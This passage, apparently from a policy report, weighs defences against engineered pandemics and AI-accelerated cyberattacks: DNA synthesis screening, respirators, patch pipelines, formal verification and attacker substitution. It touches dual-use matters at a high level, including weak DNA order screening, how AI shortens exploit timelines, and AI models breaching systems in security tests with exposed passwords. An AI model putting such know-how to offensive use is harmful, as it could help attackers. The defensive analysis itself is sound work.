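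Vaccines may be impossible for some pathogens. After 40 years there is still none for HIV, which attacks the immune cells that a vaccine relies on. Vaccines are also generally harder to make against bacteria than against viruses. Researchers in Australia who altered a mousepox virus to try to sterilise mice produced a strain that killed even vaccinated animals. Snyder-Beattie still suspects that medicine will eventually favour defenders, because anything that copies itself needs working parts that the right molecule could block. He calls the tools for designing such molecules on demand "sci-fi technology", so a funder shouldn't count on having them soon.

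### Making pathogens harder to obtain

All these defences limit the damage after a release, whereas DNA synthesis screening tries to prevent one. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies. The companies that screen compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 36 of 38 companies that sell synthetic DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In January 2026, he wrote that no American federal law required such companies to screen orders. Voluntary screening is weak because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check. Increasing the number of companies that screen from 2 to 20 might therefore make little difference, while getting the last few to comply could make a very large one. This is a strong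 argument for making screening compulsory, ideally in every country with such companies.

Screening can also help without being perfect. If it raises the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1 million, the range in Snyder-Beattie's smallpox comparison, it stops groups that can afford the first sum but not the second. It wouldn't stop Aum Shinrikyo, which by his figure spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons. Screening is weaker against sequences that nobody has recognised as dangerous, and against people who can make DNA themselves.

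AI could also cancel some of the gain from screening. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple an attacker's chance of success in several relevant areas. If so, a screening rule that halved the chance would only return it to roughly its earlier level. Amodei therefore treats screening as an addition to safeguards on AI models. Anthropic's automatic filters block answers about biological weapons and add close to 5 per cent to the cost of running some of its models. Companies that compete on price have a reason to drop such filters unless a law requires them.

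### Comparing the options

The costs below are rough, and the last column assumes that any equipment is already in place.

| Defence | Works against an unknown pathogen? | Cost | Readiness | What the public must do | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | Yes, if airborne | $10–50 each | On sale, few stockpiles | Wear them for months | Days |
| Filters and ventilation | Yes, if airborne | Low per room, high nationally | On sale | Almost nothing | Immediate |
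| Far-UVC | Probably, if airborne | High at present | On sale, little field evidence | Nothing | Immediate |
| Sequencing | Mostly | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Small programmes running | Little or nothing | Gives warning only |
| Vaccines | Not until scientists identify it | Billions of dollars | Good for some viruses | Accept vaccination | 100 days at best |
| Synthesis screening | Mainly known sequences | Low per order | Usable now | Nothing | Before an attack |

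Respirators for essential workers look like the best first purchase, because they are cheap, protect against many pathogens and need the cooperation of only a tenth of the population. Compulsory screening is also cheap and should begin without waiting for the other defences. Clean air costs more to provide everywhere, but it works even when people are tired, careless or unaware that an outbreak has begun. It also reduces ordinary colds and influenza, which offsets part of the cost. Sequencing is worth more once there is a stockpile that can be released when it detects an outbreak.

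### Where the physical defences could fail

The experience of Covid gives little reason for optimism. Snyder-Beattie could name only one large order for elastomeric respirators, from the US Defense Department. Many American firms that began making masks in 2020 closed when hospitals went back to cheap imports. In 2023, federal health officials recommended five air changes an hour in occupied buildings, and the main American society of ventilation engineers published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but neither was binding.

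Snyder-Beattie expects people to behave differently in a deadlier outbreak, and points to South Korea's success in containing the more lethal SARS virus. That expectation is reasonable when the danger is obvious, but in a silent outbreak people would have to wear masks for weeks before they saw anyone die. Governments also have to buy the equipment before anyone is frightened.

Snyder-Beattie considers the lungs the body's weakest point, since their surface is about 10,000 times that of the eyes, and rich countries already have good protection against disease in drinking water. An attack on crops would call for different preparations than an airborne attack would. His team estimated that if every crop died at once and none ever grew again, the United States could feed itself for about 500 years using bacteria that live on natural gas. Fish farmers already use these bacteria as feed. The equipment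 would cost perhaps $500 billion, and the bacteria would have to feed people before existing stocks of food ran out.

Mirror bacteria would be much harder to defend against. Biological molecules such as proteins can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. Scientists could in principle build bacteria from the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise these bacteria, which could persist in soil and dust while infecting people, animals and plants. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at between 10 and 80 per cent, a range that reflects how uncertain the risk is.

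The argument about two people in masks no longer applies to mirror bacteria. The bacteria would come from the surroundings, so nobody could filter them at the source, and a respirator's protection would fall from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. People would also need sealed rooms to eat and sleep in. About 60 per cent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, but nobody has shown that households could use them to make a safe shelter. Patel and colleagues recommend only building and testing prototypes. For now, the better defence is not to make mirror bacteria, and most of the scientists who once wanted to make them have decided against it. Snyder-Beattie guesses that this has cut the risk by a factor of two to four. He also cites an estimate that making them would cost about $500 million, far more than any known terrorist group could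 afford.

AI also threatens the plan because it could design new pathogens much faster than factories can make masks. Defenders with a more capable AI system would still be limited by how fast factories can work. This favours stockpiling early and, if attacks come repeatedly, choosing respirators over vaccines, because a mask that stops the first pathogen will probably stop later ones. However, the plan depends on somebody stopping the attacker after the first release, and on power and transport continuing to work. Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that it might not survive a nuclear war or a simultaneous cyberattack.

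### From a good idea to a working defence

Moulange argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that supporters of defensive technology too often stop once the technology exists. For example, researchers publish an AI tool they say will speed up vaccine development, but nobody has asked whether vaccine developers need it, whether it works better than what they already use, or whether they can get it to run.

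Moulange also thinks tools that help both sides equally aren't enough in biology. Better protein design could improve both vaccines and pathogens, but pathogens spread by themselves while vaccines have to be manufactured. He would rather fund tools that don't help attackers, such as methods for showing that a pathogen was engineered and tracing it to a laboratory. These could deter a government that fears retaliation, but they would do less to deter a group that wants credit for an attack.

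Moulange advises checking that the intended users want a tool, giving them early versions, and measuring how much it helps them. Researchers already run randomised trials on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, and he wants similar trials for professional defenders. He also wants those defenders to get the best AI models first, though many may get them last because they work in government laboratories with slow, restrictive computer systems.

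Even a defence as simple as a mask needs somebody to own the stockpile, know where the essential workers live, deliver within days and replace the filters six months later. Snyder-Beattie's team has set up a non-profit to work on this, but in 2025 it had only an interim chief executive. The American government may also need new rules. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* proposes lifting limits that discourage preparedness agencies from paying for defences other than drugs and vaccines. One of these agencies, BARDA, has nevertheless funded research behind the respirator that Snyder-Beattie recommends.

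Some of the missing evidence would cost very little to collect. Snyder-Beattie said he had never worn a respirator for a full working week and that his team planned to try. A power company could run the same trial with a few hundred staff and record how often and where they took their respirators off. It could then find out whether its canteen needs better air before buying 10,000 more respirators.

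## Fixing software flaws before attackers use them

Unlike a mask, a software repair costs almost nothing to copy, but it protects a computer only once it is running there. This takes five steps. Somebody discovers the flaw, and somebody confirms that it is real and that an attacker could use it. A programmer repairs it, preferably without breaking anything else. The supplier releases the repair, usually as an update or *patch*, and whoever runs the computer installs it.

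AI has sped up some of these steps far more than others.

| Step | What AI now does | What still slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds flaws by the thousand | Very little |
| Confirmation | Builds test attacks that show a flaw is real | People's time to read and check reports |
| Repair | Drafts patches | Somebody must review a patch and answer for it |
| Release | Helps with testing | Suppliers' schedules and quality checks |
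| Installation | Little so far | Restarts, short staffing, fear of breaking live systems |

### Flaws by the thousand

In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs (programs whose code anyone may read and change), and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. Each task cost about $152 on average.

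Other systems were already searching software that much of the internet depends on. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, an essay by a developer of one of these systems, cites a forecasting project's conclusion that Google's Big Sleep agent and the startup AISLE found dozens of critical flaws in Linux, cURL, OpenSSL and SQLite in 2025. The developer's system scans the code, builds an attack if it needs one to confirm a flaw, then writes and checks a patch. People choose the targets and supervise.

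In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of flaws in early testing, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026), and OpenAI developed comparable tools. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations early access to the model, so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had tools as good. By June it had extended the programme to roughly 150 organisations.

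One critic, flyingpenguin (2026), argues that Anthropic published no steps for outsiders to reproduce its results. The critic adds that all eight open-weight models tested, which anyone can download, reproduced one of Mythos's detections. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This test may overstate how well cheap models search for flaws, because a flaw is easier to recognise once somebody has shown that it exists. But if they search even half as well as the test suggests, early access gives defenders a shorter head start than it seems to, because attackers can download the same models.

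The number of publicly recorded software flaws is rising. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database logged 45,207 between January and 27 July 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 79,000. But FIRST, an international association of security teams, expects about 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). That is still over 46 per cent above its original forecast. FIRST attributes the rise partly to AI and partly to changes in how people report flaws, so not all of the increase comes from finding more flaws.

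### Checking what the AI found

A possible flaw has to be checked before anyone knows whether it is real. When Anthropic used Claude to search the Firefox browser for flaws, three of its researchers checked the first serious result, then sent it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, with a patch that Claude had written. By the time they had finished, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. Each crash might have come from a new flaw that an attacker could use, a harmless bug, or a flaw that had already been found.

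Most of the flaws that AI tools report are ruled out when checked. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that began with thousands of unchecked results from AI tools. After checking, 99 were left to report privately to six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, at most one in twenty became a report.

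When nobody does this filtering, the work falls to maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs and are often volunteers. Suppose that one report in twenty is real and that a maintainer needs two hours to reject a false one. The maintainer then spends 38 hours on false reports for each real flaw. If somebody checks the reports first, so that nine in ten of those reaching the maintainer are real, that time falls to about 13 minutes. The cURL project cancelled its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after its maintainers had to read large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. A funder could probably do more for such a project by paying for filtering and repair than by running another scanner on it.

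Anthropic publishes a running count of its findings, showing how many an outside firm has confirmed, how many Anthropic has reported, how many maintainers have acknowledged, and how many they have patched. Its staff also consider how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more. So the company can now find flaws faster than it can usefully report them. Anyone judging a bug-finding programme should ask how many flaws have been patched, because that is a much better measure of safety than the number found, which is always larger.

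### Record patches, but no matching rise in attacks

Suppliers have nonetheless released many patches. Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, according to Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026). Of the September flaws, 112 were critical. The Next Web's *Microsoft patches a record 974 flaws, and two are already under attack* reports that attackers were using two of the September flaws before the patches came out, though both were useful only to attackers who already had some access to the machine.

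In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyberattack and cyberdefence within months. That September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an article for The Record, that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

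The security firm VulnCheck found something similar for individual flaws. CyberScoop reports that the firm identified 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI's help in the first half of 2026, and that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which was in line with the rate for all flaws disclosed in the period. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be between about 0.7 and 2.2 per cent, and attackers had little time to use the flaws disclosed in June.

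Defenders may be winning, but attackers never seem to have been short of flaws. Murphy and Stone argue that they were short of skilled people, and cite a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. Finding more flaws wouldn't help attackers who already had more than they could use, and fixing more wouldn't yet hurt them much. Attackers can also get in without a software flaw, which patching can't prevent. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most did so by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys left exposed.

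### The race that starts with a patch

Releasing a patch protects those who install it but endangers those who don't, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI makes that comparison faster. According to Carrier Management, Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future told Bloomberg that attackers took an average of 72 hours to exploit a flaw in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) concludes that organisations may have only hours to install a patch, when they used to have days or weeks.

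If the clock starts when the patch comes out, the change affects organisations very differently.

| Time to install | Days exposed when attackers need 72 hours | Days exposed when they need 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 1 |
| 14 days | 11 | 13 |
| 90 days | 87 | 89 |

An organisation that installs patches in two days has lost its safety margin. One that takes three months is hardly any worse off, since it was exposed nearly all the time anyway. (The averages cover only flaws that attackers exploit at all, and most flaws never reach that point.)

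Few organisations patch flaws within two days. TechInformed attributes the delays to staff shortages, competing priorities and procedures written for slower threats. Some patches also need a restart, which interrupts whatever the machine is doing. Microsoft's *hotpatching* updates some servers without a restart, but even those servers had to restart for the September 2026 release. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. These ought to be everyone's first priority, but Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches gives a remediation rate of only 26 per cent for them.

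### Whether AI leads to code without bugs

Buterin argues that when everyone can use AI to find bugs, code will end up with almost none. The developer can run the same tools as the attacker before releasing the program, which leaves the attacker only the bugs the developer missed. This is the same saturation as in the earlier models, but Buterin adds that AI makes it practical.

Anthropic similarly expects powerful language models to help defenders more than attackers eventually, though attackers might gain more in the short term. It cites the precedent of fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs into other software to see what makes it crash. When people first used fuzzers on a large scale, some worried that they would help attackers find flaws. They did, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on important open-source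 programs. Anthropic sells language models, so it has an interest in its prediction being true.

Fuzzing, the precedent here, helped defenders but left their code far from perfect. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude examined libraries (code that many programs share) from OSS-Fuzz and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. AI may get much closer to perfection than fuzzing did, since it can reason about code as well as test it with huge numbers of inputs. But Buterin's argument works best for a new program whose developers check every change. It is little help to a hospital whose scanner runs on fifteen-year-old software from a supplier that has closed.

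### Why defenders can't use AI as freely

In September 2026, Dave Chismon argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Chismon is chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the public body that advises on computer security.

An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malicious program contacts its owner. AI systems do well at tasks with such a signal, since they can keep trying until they succeed. Defensive work often lacks one. If nobody breaks in during the month after a company adds a firewall rule, it is unclear whether the rule stopped an attack or nobody attempted one.

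Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack usually has little consequence for the attacker, but a defender acts on the live system it is trying to protect, and a patch that disables remote access for staff can do as much damage as an intruder. If an attacker's AI succeeds once in a hundred attempts and makes a thousand, it will almost certainly get in. A defender's AI that makes a thousand changes and gets 99 per cent of them right will cause ten failures, and someone will have to answer to the board for each. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which is slow.

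Chismon and Buterin disagree less than they seem to. A developer who searches code for flaws before release gets feedback as clear as an attacker's, and mistakes in the search break nothing. Chismon's objection applies mainly to installing patches and changing settings on systems in use. Whether AI favours defenders therefore depends on whether those later steps can be automated as safely as the search already is.

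Automated patches can probably become safer. The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reversibility is perhaps the easiest to improve. If one patch in a hundred breaks something and staff need eight hours to recover, each patch causes nearly five minutes of downtime on average. If they can restore the previous version in five minutes, the average falls to three seconds, and a cautious manager might well let patches install unsupervised.

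The NCSC is building a system, Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services. According to Computer Weekly, "red" and "blue" agents would work together to identify weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human intervention. The AI Security Institute also hopes that AI can help harden systems and detect threats, as it explains in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces its joint work with the NCSC. Chismon, however, calls the safety of autonomous defence an unsolved problem. He advises organisations to start with low-risk jobs, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts, and to continue their ordinary security improvements.

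### Organisations that attackers used to ignore

Many organisations run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Murphy and Stone call these *trailing-edge organisations*. The British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite also found that only 19 per cent of businesses had given any staff security training in the past year.

These organisations have mostly escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets elsewhere. Their managers' reasoning was sensible, but it depends on what an attack costs. In a hypothetical case, a small firm would pay a ransom of $5,000 and an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success, so an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. An attack that takes $3,000 of a criminal's time would lose money, but if AI cut that cost to $300, the firm would become worth attacking even though it had changed nothing.

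If a firm's basic precautions cut an attacker's chance of success to 5 per cent, the expected gain is $250, which still doesn't justify a $300 attempt. Cheap, basic measures may therefore do more to protect a small firm now than they did when attackers had no interest in it. But if an attempt costs only $30, the same precautions no longer deter attackers and only make some attacks fail. Murphy and Stone likewise warn that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because attackers will move faster too.

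Leading firms are in a much better position because they employ people who can turn new research into working defences. Some already use AI to catch flaws before release, as Google did with a bug in the SQLite database. Other companies get part of the benefit. For example, those that keep their data on Google's servers get Google's improvements automatically. But many companies also run programs that their own staff wrote, and leading firms won't search those programs for flaws.

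The neglected organisations probably won't fix this themselves in time. Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after an attack, and that they rarely pay for the harm to customers whose data leaks. If a breach would cost a company $100,000 and its customers $900,000, the company has reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the total harm would justify. These incentives are a good argument for publicly funding security at the neglected organisations or requiring it by law, but a weaker argument for subsidising firms that already protect themselves well.

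### Proving that a flaw isn't there

A defender who searches for flaws one at a time can't be sure what the search missed. *Formal verification* can rule out a whole class of flaws. Someone writes down exactly what a program must do or must never do, then proves mathematically that it complies for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof.

The most obvious target is memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities to them. A supplier that releases 100 security patches a year for a program with the usual mix of flaws would release about 30 if verification ruled out memory errors. That would mean less work for the people who install patches as well as those who write them.

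Until recently, formal verification took too much work for almost everyone. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic puts the work of verifying it at 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make verification more practical because its errors do no harm when it writes proofs. A checker rejects invalid proofs, and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that experts have examined very carefully, so a false proof is very unlikely to pass.

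The prediction came true in less than a year. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published security proofs for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. Each library came with fuzz tests, short programs that feed it inputs and check for crashes. The researchers turned "this test never fails" into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, the version that a processor runs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each of the 239 tests. People could not read proofs this long, but they don't need to if the checker is reliable.

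For any input under 64 megabytes, the proofs guarantee that the test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. That is a strong promise about a limited situation:

- It holds only for the parts of each library that the 239 tests reach.
- It assumes a program that does one thing at a time, whereas many real programs run several tasks at once and can fail when the tasks interfere.
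- It applies to RISC-V, a processor design that is much rarer than those in ordinary laptops and phones, and to a simplified model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory.
- It doesn't cover errors that cause no crash, such as accepting a wrong password.

Claude had to patch some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them, and those patches help users only after they install them. Claude found no proof for other tests, and Anthropic is publishing those statements so that others can try to prove them.

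Other groups have gone beyond some of these limits. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, the processor design used in most laptops and servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI to prove properties of the unmodified code behind the Signal messaging app. These properties go well beyond the absence of crashes and include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages.

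The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that describe what the code should do and how the processor behaves, which people have to trust. A mistake in those lines could make a valid proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that writing such descriptions is now the hard part. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are convincing. In one, researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system translated it into formal language and made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a checker would accept the false step as proved. In another study, an AI agent wrote formal statements, of which 89.5 per cent passed the computer's checks but only 60.5 per cent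 meant what they should.

Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this danger by starting from tests that programmers had already written, and by proving properties of the compiled program instead of an AI's description of it. This limited them to modest guarantees.

A proof also doesn't cover the software that the verified code runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzer found a memory error in the supporting software that ran the verified code. Verification had left a smaller and less obvious place for flaws, which is progress, but an attacker needs only one flaw. Somebody also still has to adopt the verified version, so formal verification doesn't solve the problem of installation either.

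### Where the next dollar should go

Suppose a foundation wants to protect a group of hospitals. The numbers in this example are invented. Each month, researchers find and confirm 100 serious flaws in the software the hospitals use. The suppliers can develop and release patches for 60 of them. The hospitals' IT staff can install only 20 of those patches, because they must test each one and agree a time to restart each machine.

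Finding one more flaw a month costs $2,000 a year, repairing one more costs $5,000, and installing one more fix costs $15,000.

| Extra spending per year | Found each month | Released | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| $200,000 to double discovery | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| $300,000 to double repair capacity | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| $300,000 to double installation | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| $600,000 to triple installation | 100 | 60 | 60 |

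Discovering flaws is by far the cheapest step, but while staff install fixes for fewer than 60 flaws a month, more discoveries protect no additional machines. Only more installation does, and it costs more than seven times as much per flaw. At 60 a month, staff are installing every fix the suppliers release. Each further flaw then needs both a repair and an installation, which together cost $20,000. Beyond 100 a month, each further flaw also needs a discovery, which brings the total to $22,000.

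Extra discovery could still help a little if it turned up more dangerous flaws and the suppliers and hospitals dealt with those first. Ranking flaws well helps even without extra discovery. The suppliers release 720 patches a year, and if attackers use 1.3 per cent of the flaws, about 9 of those patches fix flaws that attackers use. Staff install a third of the patches, so if they choose at random, about 6 of the 9 flaws stay open. If a ranking leads them to fix two-thirds of the dangerous flaws with the same number of patches, only about 3 stay open. The foundation should probably pay for ranking first, since that needs perhaps one analyst and a subscription to a service that tracks attacks.

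It should then spend on installing patches faster, as well as installing more of them. Hospitals that install all 60 patches on one fixed day each month leave each flaw open for about 15 days on average. An attacker who needs 24 hours to exploit a flaw would then have about two weeks to use it. Spare servers that take over during a restart, and a tested way to undo a bad patch within minutes, would let staff install the most urgent patches the same day.

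## How attackers adapt and how defence can backfire

If a hospital installs patches the day they are released, criminals may stop looking for software flaws and steal staff passwords instead. The value of the patching then depends on how much harm the criminals can do with passwords. Some defences can leave people less safe. Research on how to stop an attack can teach somebody how to carry it out, and a country that makes itself hard to hurt may frighten its rivals into arming.

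### When attackers switch

Airport metal detectors are the best-studied case of switching, or *substitution*. American airports installed them in January 1973 after years of frequent hijackings. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler's *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (2019), the economist William Landes later credited the detectors with preventing at least 2.7 American hijackings a quarter and judged them well worth their cost, but he counted only hijackings, not other attacks.

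Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether the numbers of several kinds of international terrorist attack changed when airports around the world began using metal detectors. They used quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which each kind of attack could affect the others. Hijackings fell, but kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations rose. In the long run, fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges but increased assassinations.

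Gaibulloev and Sandler report that the detectors cut hijackings by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-taking rose by about 4 a quarter at first and just over 5 in the long run. On those figures alone, the detectors reduced total harm unless the average extra hostage-taking did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a hijacking. But an updated analysis found that attacks that killed or injured people rose by about 9 a quarter at first and 12 in the long run. Few people died in hijackings at that time, so the detectors may have led to more casualties than they prevented.

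The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that hijackings fell. The data cover only five years before the detectors, and the effects of any other change at about the same time, such as the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, could be mistaken for effects of the detectors. Researchers agree more about the fall in hijackings. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, likewise found that new attempts became less likely once passengers had to pass detectors and police. They also found that fewer hijackers tried to divert flights to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime.

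Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found seven evaluations that met their standards. Averaging the findings on airport security gave 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, several of the seven studies came from the same researchers using similar data, and Lum and colleagues offered the averages only as an illustration. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to crime prevention research, adds that the results may not apply to today's airports.

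Later work found less switching. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) studied groups that had attacked aircraft or airports before airports installed metal detectors. Some kinds of attack rose afterwards, but others fell even though the detectors did nothing to block them. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) compared attacks on American targets before and after September 2001 and found that they fell both at home and abroad. If tighter security at home had pushed attackers elsewhere, attacks abroad should have risen. One reason they didn't may be that most groups hostile to the United States are busy with local conflicts and can't easily operate far away.

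But the remaining attacks abroad were more often fatal. In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), the same three researchers found that the share that killed someone rose from 23 to about 64 per cent. The number of fatal attacks abroad therefore rose too, unless the total fell by nearly two-thirds. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan explain part of the rise in the share, which was only 18 percentage points when the researchers left those countries out.

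### When switching makes things worse

When attackers respond to a defence by switching methods, they often cancel part of its benefit. But switching alone can't increase the expected harm if the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, knows all the options, and has the means to use any of them. Suppose such an attacker's favourite method has a 50 per cent chance of doing harm of 100, so the expected harm is 50. After a defender blocks it, the attacker turns to the next-best method, which has a 30 per cent chance of doing harm of 60. The expected harm falls to 18, a reduction of 32. The reduction would be smaller if the next-best method were more harmful, but the expected harm couldn't rise above 50, because the attacker would already have been using any method that exceeded it.

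A defence can raise an attacker's costs only up to the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* uses oil as an analogy. If the price of oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can use $150 of vegetable oil instead pays only $50 more. Similarly, a defence might raise the cost of one attack from $1 million to $10 million, but an attacker who can get the same result another way for $1.5 million pays only $500,000 more.

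Defence can increase total harm when what the attacker wants differs from what the defender loses. If hijacking becomes harder, a hijacker who wanted publicity or a ransom might do nearly as well from a kidnapping or a bombing, which could kill more people. Defensive work can also increase total harm by revealing a better option to the attacker.

*Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, an essay signed ASB, gives a hypothetical example of how defence can backfire. An attacker can choose from ten biological attacks. In an emergency, defenders could quickly find a countermeasure for nine of them, but the tenth has none, and nobody knows which it is. An attacker who chooses blindly has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the tenth. If defenders study all ten in advance and find countermeasures for nine, they reveal which attack has none, and the attacker can choose that one.

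In this example the research raises the chance of an unstoppable attack from 10 to 100 per cent. But the example assumes that emergency countermeasures would arrive in time and that the attacker could make any of the ten. Suppose instead that each of the nine would do harm of 40 before a countermeasure was ready, and the tenth would do harm of 100. An attacker choosing at random would then do harm of 46 on average. If the tenth is so hard to make that only one attempt in four succeeds, steering the attacker to it cuts the expected harm to 25. Defenders could also do the research without revealing which one they failed to solve, though secrecy has drawbacks.

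How readily attackers switch depends on who they are. Kenneth Alibek, a former Soviet weapons official, wrote that an enemy who knows soldiers are vaccinated against anthrax can turn to smallpox or plague. But ASB had the impression that many Soviet scientists worked on only one microbe, and so might have tried to defeat a vaccine against it before moving to another. One reader replied that switching would usually be easier, since a programme could use an existing pathogen and known methods. The Soviet programme did some switching and some work on defeating vaccines. A lone attacker who strikes only once may not adapt at all.

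A countermeasure can also do more good than its designers intended. A government developing two biological weapons may abandon the whole programme if a countermeasure makes one of them useless. ASB expects better methods of tracing attacks to have this effect on governments that want weapons for assassination or sabotage, but not on those that want them as a last-resort deterrent.

Attacks can move between countries as well as between methods. Suppose a terrorist group will attack one of two countries, doing harm of 10, and is equally likely to choose either, so each country's expected loss is 5. At a cost of 3, a country can fortify itself enough to send the attack to its neighbour. If both fortify, the group is again equally likely to attack either, and each country's expected loss rises to 8, including the cost of fortifying. Yet fortifying lowers a country's expected loss whatever its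 neighbour does, from 5 to 3 if the neighbour is unfortified and from 10 to 8 if it is fortified. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe this kind of race, in which governments overspend on defences that mostly deflect attacks, and recommend that governments choose such defences jointly.

A proposal for a defence should name the attacker's next two or three options and estimate each one's chance of success and likely harm. A proposal that counts only the attacks the defence would block probably overstates the benefit. If one of these options is nearly as bad as the blocked attack, the money may be better spent on a weaker defence that covers both.

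### When research on threats creates new ones

Defenders often want to know what an attacker could do, and in biology the surest way to find out is to try it. Enemark (2006), in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, accepts that most American biodefence is harmless but criticises this part of it, known as threat assessment. Three secret projects, which journalists revealed in September 2001, show what it can involve:

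- Under Project Clear Vision, from 1997 to 2000, contractors built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading bacteria, using harmless substitutes for the pathogen.
- Under Project Bacchus, in 1999 and 2000, officials tested whether terrorists could assemble an anthrax factory from commercial equipment without anyone noticing. The factory worked and produced two pounds of harmless bacteria.
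- Under Project Jefferson, in 2001, scientists set out to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian researchers had already described.

Enemark considers Clear Vision the most likely of the three projects to have broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty allows governments to keep pathogens for protective purposes but makes no such exception for devices designed to deliver them as weapons. The United States had left all three projects out of the declarations that treaty members had agreed to exchange.

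A pathogen used in such work may escape from the laboratory, or somebody may steal it or the knowledge of how to make it. Other governments may copy the research because they distrust its purpose or want a countermeasure of their own. The scientists may also guess wrongly about what a real attacker would choose, and so take these risks to prepare for a threat that exists only in their own laboratory. The weapons expert Jonathan Tucker called this error "mirror-imaging", and Enemark warned that it could leave the United States in an arms race with itself.

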